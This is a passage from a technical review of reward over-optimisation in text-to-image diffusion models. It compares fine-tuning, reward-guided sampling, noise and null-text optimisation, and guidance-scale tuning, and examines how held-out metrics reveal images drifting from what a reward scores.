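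Wang, Li and colleagues separated these effects with an ablation that kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates. This greatly reduced the dark drift, although the evidence is visual. The UniGenBench score rose only from 63.62 to 64.32, while the full method, which uses a pairwise judge, reached 69.46. The conversion seems to have fixed much of the style problem, but most of the measured gain came from the better judge. The added time is modest. With groups of eight, computing the rewards takes seven seconds per training step instead of three.

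Adding a CLIP reward to the pairwise method brought back a mild trade-off. UniGenBench and GenEval rose by less than a point each, but all four quality scores fell slightly, with PickScore going from 23.02 to 22.86. The images showed no obvious reward hacking.

### A target and a held-out score that part later

A held-out metric can show different results depending on the length of the training run. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward model scores the compressed version of an image directly, which saves the computation needed to decode it. They trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons from HPSv3's dataset and kept PickScore out of the optimisation as a check.

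They first used it to fine-tune the same generator for 150 steps with ReFL, which follows the reward's gradient. The reward and PickScore rose together, with no obvious sign of reward hacking.

In a much longer run with a fast version of Flow-GRPO, PickScore again rose with the reward at first, but later it stalled or declined while the reward fluctuated or levelled off. By step 780 the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any. It also drifted towards an animated or illustrated style whenever the prompt did not ask for realism.

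PickScore gave only a weak warning here. It stalled, but a developer could not have told from this that strangers had appeared in the pictures. The target score had also stopped rising, so a developer looking for the usual pattern, in which the target rises while the independent metric falls, would not have found it.

Liu, Yang and colleagues report that KL penalties and tighter limits on each update delayed these problems in Flow-GRPO, and that mixing in the original training objective delayed them in ReFL. They also noticed that their reward model tends to score an attractive image with small mismatches to the prompt higher than a plainer one that follows it exactly.

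*DiT-Reward* found a related weakness in another reward model built from an image generator, which it compared with HPSv3 in matched Flow-GRPO runs. The two reward models had learned from the same preference data, but training on them changed the generator in different ways. The paper suggests that a generator's features are better at judging structure, while HPSv3's vision-language model is better at judging whether an image follows the text. A reward model's training data is therefore not enough to predict which other scores will fall.

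### Adding more rewards

Using several rewards at once is an obvious remedy if each one neglects something. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 120 steps on CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore. They then added a fourth reward, either for legible text or for GenEval's object checks, and trained for another 60 steps.

The baseline gives each reward a fixed weight. The paper's method, ReCAST, keeps the same total weights but concentrates each reward on the denoising steps where it is most informative. GenEval's checks, for example, count for more in the early steps, when the layout forms. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods under five sets of weights with three random seeds each, giving 15 matched pairs for each choice of fourth reward. They kept four other metrics out of training.

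Both methods beat the base model on all four held-out metrics when the fourth reward was legible text, but not when it was GenEval. The table shows these results, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets. The last column counts how often the baseline's average fell below the base model, using the paper's separate results for each set of weights.

| Held-out metric | Base model | Fixed weights | ReCAST | Fixed weights below base model |
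|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.024 | 1.198 (0.165) | 1.289 (0.122) | 1 of 5 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.949 | 5.864 (0.120) | 5.968 | 4 of 5 |
| HPSv3 | 9.19 | 8.02 (0.95) | 8.58 (0.56) | 5 of 5 |
| UnifiedReward-2 | 2.682 | 2.671 (0.085) | 2.705 (0.046) | 2 of 5 |

With fixed weights, the GenEval reward rose from 0.244 to 0.873, but three of the four held-out averages fell below the base model. UnifiedReward-2 dropped by 0.011, a small fraction of its variation between seeds. HPSv3 dropped by 1.17 and was below the base model under every set of weights, so it is the clearest sign of damage. But the 95% confidence interval for the HPSv3 average, based on three seeds, runs from about 5.7 to 10.4, which includes the base model's 9.19.

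Some of the damage probably came from a few bad runs. When the weight on HPSv2 was doubled, the baseline's ImageReward averaged 0.990 with a standard deviation of 0.562, so at least one seed must have scored much lower than the others. With equal weights, scores varied little between seeds, and only the HPSv3 score was lower than the base model's.

HPSv2 was one of the four training rewards, and its score rose from 0.213 to 0.313. Including it did not prevent a fall in the score from HPSv3, the preference model that succeeded it.

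ReCAST and the baseline tied on the training rewards in this setting, so comparing them is fair. ReCAST had the higher average on all four held-out metrics but won only 9 or 10 of the 15 pairs on each. If the two methods were equally good, ReCAST would still win at least 10 of 15 independent pairs about 15% of the time, and these pairs are not fully independent because runs with the same seed share their first 120 steps. The evidence is stronger with legible text, where ReCAST won between 11 and 13 of the 15 pairs.

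Training on one score can also raise the others. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same generator on HPSv3 alone, and all five held-out metrics rose. ImageReward went from −0.54 to −0.18. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this means the trained model would win about 59% of comparisons with the base model. UnifiedReward rose from 2.10 to 2.32 and DeQA from 3.35 to 3.56. In the sample images, the trained model wrote the requested text on a shopfront, which the base model had failed to do. The base model's low ImageReward left plenty of room for improvement, as did the low grades of the smaller Janus-Pro.

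### Which held-out metrics fell?

Most of these studies report a single checkpoint for each run, so they show which metrics fell but not always which fell first.

| Study | Trained on | Held-out metrics that fell | Held-out metrics that rose or did not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | HPSv2 | Detector and prompt-match scores, before the collapse | Aesthetic score |
| Hong and colleagues | Detector or prompt-match judge | HPSv2, aesthetic score, DeQA | Prompt-match score, in the larger model's detector run |
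| Wang, Li and colleagues | HPSv2 | UniGenBench, GenEval, T2I-CompBench | PickScore, ImageReward, aesthetic score, UnifiedReward |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | UnifiedReward, or HPSv2 and CLIP | None | All |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Latent reward model | PickScore, late in the run | No others tracked |
| Chen and colleagues | Four rewards, including GenEval | HPSv3, and less clearly the aesthetic score | ImageReward |

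Most of the useful warnings of over-optimisation came from metrics unlike the target. Training on a preference model lowered scores for objects and their positions, while training on one of those object or position scores lowered scores for appearance. A second preference model was less reliable, since PickScore and ImageReward both rose in the run trained on HPSv2 even though its images became over-saturated.

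In the two runs where none of the other scores fell, the fault was a change in colour or brightness across the whole picture. Comparing the average brightness and saturation with the base model's would probably have detected it.

### Reward gradients and reinforcement learning

All the failures in the table come from reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that reward-gradient methods such as ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward model's gradient directly.

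There is some evidence that training an image generator on one reward can worsen its other scores and its images. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, which introduced DRaFT, shows images from generators trained on HPSv2 or PickScore and describes both generators as overfitted, with less diversity and photorealism. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. The HPSv2 score rose, while other reward scores and the images got worse.

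Kim and Sim compare this to an adversarial attack, as Ho and Salimans did with classifier guidance. They measured how exposed the reward model was by moving each image a small distance ρ in the direction that lowers its reward fastest. With g for the reward's gradient with respect to the image,

sharpness = average of [r(x) − r(x − ρ · g/‖g‖)]

For small ρ, sharpness is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient, so a high value means a barely visible change can shift the score a lot. During training, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

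Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because if sharpness rises and quality falls during training, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kim and Sim's intervention is stronger evidence. They replaced each image's reward with the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood around it, and did the same for small changes to the generator's weights, so that an isolated spike in the reward counted for little. With this change, the other metrics improved along with HPSv2.

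Reinforcement learning is less likely to find such spikes. It learns from random changes, and in a space of 10,000 dimensions a random change typically has only about 1% of its length along any given direction. The precise pattern that would fool a reward model is therefore hard to find by chance. Over-saturation, darkness and extra people are much easier to find, because the generator's ordinary images already vary slightly in these features.

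McAllister and colleagues traced Flow-GRPO's drift to the random part of its updates, and they estimate that close to half of the individual changes may lower the reward. Their method reached higher rewards with fewer artifacts. So some of the damage in Flow-GRPO runs comes from the training method and would occur even with a better reward model.

The held-out metrics PickScore and ImageReward fell when Kim and Sim trained on HPSv2 by gradient, but rose when Wang, Li and colleagues trained on it by reinforcement learning. This may be because gradient training exploits weaknesses peculiar to HPSv2, whereas reinforcement learning favours broad features, such as strong colour, that all the preference models score highly. If so, a second preference model is a better check on gradient training than on reinforcement learning. But the two studies also used different generators and different amounts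 of training, and either difference could explain the contrast.

Liu, Yang and colleagues used both reinforcement learning and ReFL with one reward model, and the reinforcement learning run was the one that went wrong. However, that run had generated about 450,000 images by step 780, while the ReFL run used 38,400. The amount of optimisation may explain the result better than the choice of method.

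## What happens when a reward steers the sampling itself?

Reinforcement learning and ReFL change the generator's weights, so one round of training affects every later image. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and applies the reward to each image during sampling, so a developer can change the reward without retraining. But steering can also push a single image very hard toward a high reward, and it can overshoot even when the reward has no flaws.

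### One step of reward-gradient guidance

Reward-gradient guidance adds three operations to each sampling step:

1. Predict the finished image. Setting t_next to 0 in the sampler's formula jumps straight to the end and gives x̂ = x − t · v(x, t, c).
2. Score the prediction with the reward model, which gives r(x̂, c).
3. Push the noisy image uphill. Backpropagation through the reward model and the generator shows how each value in the current noisy image x affects the score. The sampler then adds a multiple of this gradient to its ordinary step:

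x_next = x + (t_next − t) · v(x, t, c) + η_t · λ · ∇ₓ r(x̂, c)

Here λ is the reward-guidance scale and η_t is a step size that depends on the noise level. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of guidance as slow, because of the backpropagation, and prone to reward hacking.

The first operation hides an approximation. Ideal guidance, which samples the tilted distribution with β = 1/λ, takes account of every finished image X that could still emerge from x. It follows the gradient of

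log E[exp(λ · r(X)) | x]

No one can compute this average exactly for a real image generator. Practical methods estimate it from a few sampled endings, often just one, or from the prediction x̂.

### Overshooting with a flawless reward

Dandapanthula and Boffi show that this approximation is enough to cause over-optimisation. In the simplest version of their example, an "image" is a single number x. The base model draws x from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and the reward is −(x − a)². This reward has no loopholes, since a higher score always means that x is closer to the target a.

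The tilted distribution is also Gaussian. Its log-probability is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) − λ(x − a)² plus a constant, and collecting the terms in x² and x gives

variance = σ²/(1 + 2s), share of the distance from μ to a = 2s/(1 + 2s), where s = λσ²

Guidance from one sampled ending produces a different Gaussian:

variance = σ² · e^(−2s), share of the distance = √(πs) · e^(−s) · erfi(√s)

The function erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of e^(u²) from 0 to z. When s = 1, the ideal mean moves 2/3 of the way to the optimum, and the ideal variance is a third of the original. Under one-sample guidance the mean moves 1.77 × 0.368 × 1.65 = 1.08 of the way, and the variance shrinks to e^(−2) = 0.14 of the original. The error depends strongly on s:

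| s = λσ² | Mean, ideal | Mean, one sample | Variance, ideal | Variance, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

Weak guidance is nearly correct. Once s exceeds about 0.85, the mean overshoots the point the reward favours most, and at s = 3 almost all the variety is gone.

The target score alone can't reveal the problem. Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1, a = 3 and λ = 1. The average reward is −10 for the base model, −1.33 for the ideal distribution and −0.19 for one-sample guidance, so one-sample guidance looks best. But its KL divergence from the base model is 5.8, compared with 2.2 for the ideal distribution. At λ = 1, the extra 1.14 in reward doesn't justify the extra 3.6 in KL divergence.

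One-sample guidance pushes too hard because it does not account for the uncertainty that remains partway through sampling. Suppose the finished number, given the current noisy one, has mean m and variance v. One-sample guidance follows, on average, the gradient of −λ(m − a)². Ideal guidance follows the gradient of −λ(m − a)²/(1 + 2λv), which is weaker while much of the outcome is still undecided. In this example, scoring the single prediction x̂ gives the same excessive push as one sample, because x̂ equals m.

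The benefit of using more samples grows slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that k samples can shift the final distribution away from the one-sample result by at most a constant times √(log k). Going from 8 samples to 64 raises that limit by only 41%.

### The damping schedule

The same formula suggests a cheap correction, which is to divide the guidance scale by 1 + 2λv at every step. With the clock running from 1 for noise to 0 for the finished image, the schedule is

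λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λv_t), v_t = σ²t²/(t² + (1 − t)²σ²)

When λσ² = 1, the scale starts at a third of its full value and reaches the full value at the end. For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and a quadratic reward, this schedule recovers the tilted distribution exactly. A constant reduction can't do the same. In the worked case, cutting λ to 55% of its value gives the right variance but moves the mean 0.77 of the way instead of 0.67.

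Real images don't have a single variance σ², so Dandapanthula and Boffi treat σ as a setting to tune. Most of their main FLUX.1 tests used λ = 100 and σ = 0.1, with σ = 0.05 or 0.15 for two of the prompts. At σ = 0.1, the formula gives a scale of 33 at the start, 34 at t = 0.5 and about 48 at t = 0.1, so damping is nearly the same as using a constant scale of 33 for most of the run. The undamped comparisons at lower scales used 30 or 50, which makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the shape of the schedule.

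Damping also can't repair a bad reward, because it only brings the images closer to the tilted distribution.

### Why best of n can choose between modes

A second failure can occur when likely images form separate clusters, called modes. Pictures with a correctly spelled sign and pictures with a misspelled one might form two modes, with few plausible pictures in between. A gradient shows how to improve the current picture slightly, but small improvements may never lead from one mode to the other.

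Dandapanthula and Boffi make this exact with two equally likely clusters, one on each side of zero, and a reward that is 0 on the right and −R on the left. The reward is flat within each cluster, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and guidance has no effect. The chance of finishing in the better cluster is:

| Method | Chance of the better cluster |
|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) |
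| Gradient guidance with any finite number of samples | 1/2 |
| Best of n guided images | 1 − 1/2ⁿ |

Best of n works because each attempt starts from new noise and so has another chance of landing in the better cluster. With four attempts, the chance that at least one lands there is 94%, and a simulation gave 93%. However, n has to suit the size of the reward, because selection can also overshoot. If λR = 2, the tilted distribution puts 88% of its probability on the better cluster. Three attempts match this, but eight attempts select that cluster 99.6% of the time.

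Kim, Kim and colleagues move the selection into the sampling run. At several steps, their method finds the candidate whose predicted finished image scores highest and pulls the other candidates towards it, without using the reward's gradient. It came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with ordinary best of n and a method that repeatedly copies promising candidates. They also prove that it corresponds to a sample-based estimate of tilted guidance as λ grows without limit. In that limit, the base model's probabilities no longer limit the reward's influence, and the main protection left is that the method aims at one of the sampler's own predictions. Held-out metrics are as necessary for this method as for gradient-based steering.

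### How much of the image evidence is numerical?

Most of Dandapanthula and Boffi's evidence from FLUX.1 consists of small sets of pictures, so it shows what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often. In one test, the reward was the brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere, and ordinary guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder described in the prompt. They saw similar losses with ImageReward, where an archaeologist had no brush and a scene meant to show a miner above and below ground in two halves became a single dramatic view. The damped versions kept the brush and the split.

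The one table of image results comes from the ECLIPSE diner prompt. It gives the vision-language model's average probability of a legible sign over 20 images per method, with two standard errors in brackets:

| Method | One image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 (0.074) | 0.904 (0.008) |
| Guided, one sample | 0.626 (0.104) | 0.901 (0.037) |
| Guided, eight samples | 0.776 (0.070) | 0.910 (0.024) |
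| Guided, damped | 0.826 (0.029) | 0.914 (0.018) |

Ordinary guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. This is better described as failed optimisation than as reward hacking, the term Dandapanthula and Boffi use. Damping avoided the drop, but its lead over unguided sampling is within the margin of error. With best-of-16 selection, all four methods scored nearly the same. The eight-sample run used half the guidance scale of the one-sample run, so its better result may not come from the extra samples.

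None of these image tests used a held-out metric. Common guidance provably overshoots in the Gaussian case, and the pictures are consistent with that, but the size of the effect in a real image generator has not been measured.

### Steering from one class to another

The ICML 2026 case study *When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* provides held-out measurements of this kind. Instead of a written prompt, its generator takes a class label from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes such as "panda" and "lion". The researchers set the generator to one class and steered it with HPSv2, which scored the image against a text prompt for another class. They tested 50 such pairs, ranging from closely related to distant classes as measured by the distance between their CLIP text embeddings.

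For related classes, steering worked. When they steered from panda to lion, a held-out image classifier gave an average probability of 0.81 that the result was a lion. Beyond a certain distance, the scores separated:

| Measure | Steered images, distant classes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, the steering reward | 0.34 | Near the value when label and prompt match |
| Two held-out classifiers, probability of the prompt's class | About 0.14 | 0.81 for panda to lion, on one classifier |
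| ImageReward | −0.71 | +0.30 when label and prompt match |
| DINOv2 image features | Far from both classes | – |

Judged by HPSv2 alone, steering would seem to have succeeded equally well at any distance. If the prompts in both groups were similar, the ImageReward gap means that, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a steered image would win only about 27% of comparisons with a matched one. The DINOv2 features of the failed images resembled neither class, which shows, as the classifiers alone can't, that these images were not simply good pictures of the original class. The same pattern appeared when PickScore was the steering reward.

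The sampler comes from *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026). That paper had already steered with ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore in turn, and scored the results with reward models not used for steering. That check would have worked in the case study, since ImageReward detected the failures under HPSv2 steering.

All four checks come from the same family of CLIP-style pretraining, so the researchers treat them as proxies. The successes are less certain than the failures, because shared blind spots could more easily make every check accept a bad image, including some of the apparent lions, than reject a good one. A stronger limitation is that the set-up deliberately gives the generator and the reward conflicting instructions. This is a useful stress test, but it doesn't show how often steering fails when both receive the same prompt.

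In the case study, the researchers also tried adding a term to the reward for images that a classifier recognises as valid. Giving this term more weight preserved the class better but lowered the steering reward, and they present it as a trade-off rather than a fix. A classifier used this way becomes part of the target, so other classifiers are needed to check the images.

### Combining rewards with a few trusted scores

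Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, steered a similar ImageNet generator towards text prompts with a weighted sum of HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP scores. They fitted the weights to a small number of trusted judgements from a larger vision-language reward model, and 32 scored images were enough for each pair of class and prompt. They did not use the larger model during steering.

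They also estimated what ideal guidance with the trusted reward would produce, and measured two distances from it. The reward gap is the difference in average trusted reward. The energy distance compares the two sets of images in an embedding space. Lower is better for both. The figures are averages over seven pairs.

| Steering reward | Reward gap | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.51 | 0.068 |
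| Four scores, equal weights | 2.73 | 0.060 |
| Best single score | 2.57 | 0.050 |
| SLOP, an earlier calibrated mixture | 1.98 | 0.120 |
| Fitted weighted sum | 1.27 | 0.032 |

SLOP closed most of the reward gap, yet its images were further from the ideal distribution than unsteered ones, even at the guidance strength that gave it its lowest energy distance. Sargood and colleagues chose the strength for each method in this way. A nearly correct average reward therefore doesn't mean the images match the ideal distribution. The fitted mixture did best on both measures, but choosing the strength this way needs reference images scored by the trusted model, which a developer may not have.

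Their theory also shows that if images with identical scores on all four metrics can differ in quality, no formula that combines those scores can detect the difference. It further shows that one image can beat another on every available score and still be worse by the trusted score.

### Optimising the noise

Gradient guidance makes its adjustments during a single sampling run, whereas the method in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) repeats the whole run many times. The method, DNO, generates an image M(z) from noise z, scores it with the reward r, and backpropagates to the noise. It then changes the noise slightly and generates the image again, with the aim of maximising r(M(z)). DNO adjusts both the starting noise and the noise added at every later step.

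This gave high target scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.37 to 7.20 after three minutes of optimisation per image, and to 8.59 in the longest run. Best of n reached 6.53 in ten minutes. But some images became unlike what the base model normally produces. With brightness as the reward, the prompt "black duck" gave a white duck after 50 steps.

Tang and colleagues trace such failures to unnatural noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from a noise vector of 16,384 numbers, and a random Gaussian vector of that size nearly always has a length between 126 and 130. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but random sampling never comes close to it, so the generator has not learned to handle it. An optimiser can easily reach such vectors.

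Their remedy penalises noise that no longer looks random. It cuts z into small pieces and checks whether their average is close to zero, their variances close to one, and their entries uncorrelated. It repeats the checks after random shuffles, which can expose hidden patterns. The objective becomes

r(M(z)) + γ · E[log p₁ + log p₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are bounds on the probability that real noise would deviate so far, the average is over shuffles, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty addresses only images that come from abnormal noise. If ordinary noise can produce a bad image that the reward overrates, the penalty has no reason to prevent it.

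Tang and colleagues tested this over 1,000 random seeds. When they rewarded brightness in images of black animals and darkness in images of white ones, the penalty slowed optimisation slightly but kept CLIP similarity and a second image–text score much higher. They then optimised the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore one at a time, using the other two as held-out metrics. When the aesthetic score was the target, the penalty stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from falling without noticeably slowing the target's rise. The effect was weaker than in the brightness test, probably because these rewards conflict less with the prompt, and the noise itself stayed closer to normal.

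In *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), DNO optimises PickScore on the larger generator SDXL for up to 30 steps, and unnatural noise appears in finely textured areas as the steps increase. The paper attributes the noise to reward models' sensitivity to fine patterns, an explanation similar to Kim and Sim's comparison of gradient training to an adversarial attack. In *MIRA* (2025), another method that works at sampling time, a stronger regularisation penalty lowered the target reward and raised CLIPScore, as expected.

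### Optimising the empty prompt

Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, adjust the embedding of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. Rearranging the guidance formula shows why this is powerful:

v_guided = w · v(x, c) − (w − 1) · v(x, ∅)

At a CFG scale of 7.5, the empty-prompt prediction has a weight of −6.5, so changing it in effect changes what the sampler steers away from. Null-TTA optimises the empty prompt's embedding at each denoising step and penalises changes in both the embedding and the resulting predictions. It also tries three candidates for the next noisy image and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The argument is that text embeddings carry meaning, so changing one should change what the picture shows rather than add invisible noise.

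The paper compares Null-TTA with DNO and with DAS, a 2025 method that carries 16 candidates through sampling and repeatedly copies the promising ones. DAS had held up well in Lee and colleagues' aesthetic-score test. Here the target was PickScore and the generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Metric | Base model | DAS | DNO | Null-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (target) | 0.218 | 0.258 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
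| HPSv2 | 0.279 | 0.289 | 0.290 | 0.294 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.232 | 5.382 | 5.075 | 5.431 |
| ImageReward | 0.339 | 0.871 | 0.396 | 0.946 |

Null-TTA scored best on every metric, and only DNO's aesthetic score fell below the base model's. The table therefore supports the claim that a method can reach a high target score without lowering the others.

The sizes of the gains are less reassuring. On the usual scale, Null-TTA raised PickScore from 21.8 to 31.5, whereas even generators trained directly on PickScore averaged only about 23 in the GRPO-Guard tests. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, taken literally, Null-TTA's images would beat the base model's more than 99.9% of the time. The same calculation gives 82% with HPSv2 and 65% with ImageReward. Null-TTA's PickScore gain over DAS was larger than DAS's gain over the base model, but the ImageReward difference between Null-TTA and DAS implies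 a win rate of only 52%. Most of the PickScore increase from DAS to Null-TTA looks like error in PickScore.

People also preferred Null-TTA. In a blind study with 16 participants and 800 evaluations, they ranked it first 42.2% of the time, against 30.9% for DNO and 26.9% for DAS. The study did not include the base model, so it can't show that any of the three methods improved the images. Participants also ranked DNO first slightly more often than DAS, though DAS scored higher on both ImageReward and the aesthetic score.

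A smaller test with HPSv2 as the target has the shape of over-optimisation. The setting γ, unrelated to DNO's, controls how quickly the method relaxes its penalty and increases its optimisation steps:

| γ | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.318 | 0.225 | 5.404 | 0.664 |
| 0.008 | 0.346 | 0.228 | 5.449 | 0.741 |
| 0.016 | 0.399 | 0.226 | 5.266 | 0.700 |

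All four scores rose from the first setting to the second. At the third, the target score made its largest gain and all three held-out metrics fell. The falls are small, and the averages come from three seeds with no spread reported, but the held-out metrics all moved in the same direction. The paper's default is the second setting, 0.008, where the held-out scores peak. If this test was used to choose the default, those metrics are not fully held out.

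The hardest test used small JPEG file size as the target reward. Because this reward has no gradient, Null-TTA estimated one by trying small random changes to the embedding.

| Method | File size, kB | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 81.5 | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.236 | 0.338 |
| DNO | 30.1 | 0.190 | 0.236 | 3.988 | −1.541 |
| Null-TTA | 33.7 | 0.204 | 0.253 | 4.649 | −0.893 |

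Null-TTA did less damage than DNO, though it also compressed the images slightly less. All four held-out metrics still fell well below the base model's, and the drop in ImageReward implies that its images would win only about 23% of comparisons with the originals. Some loss is expected, since plainer pictures make smaller files. But the result contradicts the paper's broader claim that optimising a meaningful text embedding prevents reward hacking. Changing the embedding can also produce meaningful changes that make the picture worse, such as removing most of what the prompt asked for.

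## How should the guidance scale be chosen?

A developer can over-optimise images just by trying several CFG scales and keeping the one with the highest score, without training the generator or following a reward's gradient. Scores on several popular metrics keep improving as the scale increases, even after the images have begun to look worse.

### Scores that rise with the scale

*Guidance Matters* (2026) gives an example with SDXL and the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse". At CFG scales of 5.5, 10, 15 and 20, the images scored 31.45, 32.23, 32.57 and 32.60 on HPSv2, while the colours became oversaturated and artifacts appeared. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply that people would prefer the last image to the first 76% of the time.

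Averages over 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts also tend to rise:

| CFG scale | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 28.51 | 0.845 | 22.50 | 6.112 |
| 7.47 | 28.90 | 0.955 | 22.63 | 6.115 |
| 8.91 | 29.05 | 0.990 | 22.64 | 6.103 |
| 13.51 | 28.80 | 0.909 | 22.40 | 6.003 |
| 15.05 | 29.30 | 1.032 | 22.61 | 5.992 |

The rows come from separate comparisons that may have used different samplers, which could explain the dip at 13.51. From the first row to the last, the HPSv2 score rises by 0.79 points, which is equivalent to winning 69% of comparisons. The rise in ImageReward is equivalent to winning 55%.

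The paper is inconsistent about PickScore. The caption to its chart of scores against scale lists PickScore and the aesthetic score as the only metrics that don't keep rising between 5.5 and 20. But its discussion groups PickScore with HPSv2 and ImageReward as "largely affected" by large scales and calls only the aesthetic score fair. The averages fit the caption better. PickScore rises by 0.14 up to a scale of about 9, equivalent to a win rate of 53%, and gains nothing after that. The aesthetic score barely changes up to about 9 and is 0.12 lower at 15. A developer who tuned the scale on PickScore would therefore stop at a moderate value, while one who used HPSv2 would keep raising it. Neither PickScore nor the aesthetic score falls far enough to show on its own that the scale is too high.

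Some of the rise in the other scores is deserved, because stronger guidance does make images follow their prompts more closely. The paper also tested SDXL on OneIG-Bench, which has separate scores for faithfulness to the prompt, prompts that need reasoning, and diversity:

| CFG scale | Faithfulness | Reasoning | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.564 | 0.193 | 0.440 |
| 7.0 | 0.582 | 0.200 | 0.424 |
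| 8.0 | 0.594 | 0.205 | 0.417 |
| 9.0 | 0.594 | 0.213 | 0.411 |
| 10.0 | 0.594 | 0.223 | 0.404 |

Faithfulness stops improving at about 8, but diversity falls at every step.

Colour explains some of the rest. The researchers took 20 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and changed only their colour saturation. HPSv2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20 photographs, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The content of the photographs stayed the same, so a better match to the prompt can't be the reason. The researchers suggest that people like vivid pictures, so models trained on their choices learn to score vivid pictures highly.

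PickScore may not reward high guidance scales because it favours different colours from HPSv2. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) compared the two preference models on inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. HPSv2 favoured bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours, whereas PickScore favoured dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. If this also holds for whole images, PickScore would give lower scores to the vivid colours that strong guidance adds. It would then be a useful check on the CFG scale, but only because it has the opposite bias.

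### Why strong guidance oversaturates

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber traced the colour problem to one part of the CFG formula in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024). Write x̂_c for the finished image that the network predicts with the prompt and x̂_∅ for its prediction with an empty one. The guided prediction is then

x̂_guided = x̂_c + (w − 1) · Δ, where Δ = x̂_c − x̂_∅

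Like any vector, Δ splits into a part parallel to x̂_c and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel part is k · x̂_c, with

k = ⟨Δ, x̂_c⟩ / ‖x̂_c‖²

where the angle brackets mean the dot product. Adding only this part to the prediction gives

x̂_c + (w − 1) · k · x̂_c = [1 + (w − 1)k] · x̂_c

This multiplies the whole image by a constant. If zero stands for mid-grey, the multiplication pushes every pixel away from grey, which raises both contrast and colour saturation. With k = 0.03, every sampling step multiplies the prediction by 1.14 at a scale of 5.5 and by 1.42 at a scale of 15.

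Sadat and colleagues found that applying only the perpendicular part improved the sample images without oversaturating them, while the parallel part alone did little except increase saturation. Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), therefore drops the parallel part. It also caps the length of Δ and subtracts a fraction of the earlier updates, which keeps the sampler from pushing repeatedly in the same direction.

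On SDXL at a scale of 15, APG lowered average saturation from 0.28 to 0.18 and contrast from 0.24 to 0.17. FID, measured against real photographs, improved slightly from 26.29 to 25.35. CLIP similarity on Stable Diffusion was 0.31 with or without APG, so the images matched the prompt equally well by that measure.

The parallel part may not cause all of the excess saturation. On an ImageNet generator, ordinary CFG gave a saturation of 0.46 and APG gave 0.33. APG without the projection gave 0.37, so the cap and the subtraction removed most of the excess without the projection. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found that removing the parallel part also had a limited effect with autoguidance, which steers away from a weaker model's prediction instead of the prediction for an empty prompt. The parallel part made up 50–60% of the length of Δ, but removing it raised the highest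 usable scale only from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3.

### The effective guidance scale

Many newer guidance methods have higher reported preference scores than plain CFG. Since a larger CFG scale also raises those scores, a new method could look better only because it guides more strongly. *Guidance Matters* tests for this by calculating which CFG scale each method resembles.

Let v* be the method's final prediction at one sampling step, and let d = v(x, c) − v(x, ∅) be the direction in which CFG pushes. Plain CFG with scale ω would predict v(x, ∅) + ω · d. The scale that comes closest to v* minimises

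‖v* − v(x, ∅) − ω · d‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives

ω_t = ⟨v* − v(x, ∅), d⟩ / ‖d‖²

Suppose the velocities have only two components, with d = (2, 0) and v* − v(x, ∅) = (16, 3). Then ω_t = 32/4 = 8, and the remainder is (0, 3), which no CFG scale could produce because it is perpendicular to d. The method's effective guidance scale is the average of ω_t over all steps. The paper uses predicted noise instead of velocities, but the ratio is the same because differences in predicted noise are proportional to differences in velocity at any given step.

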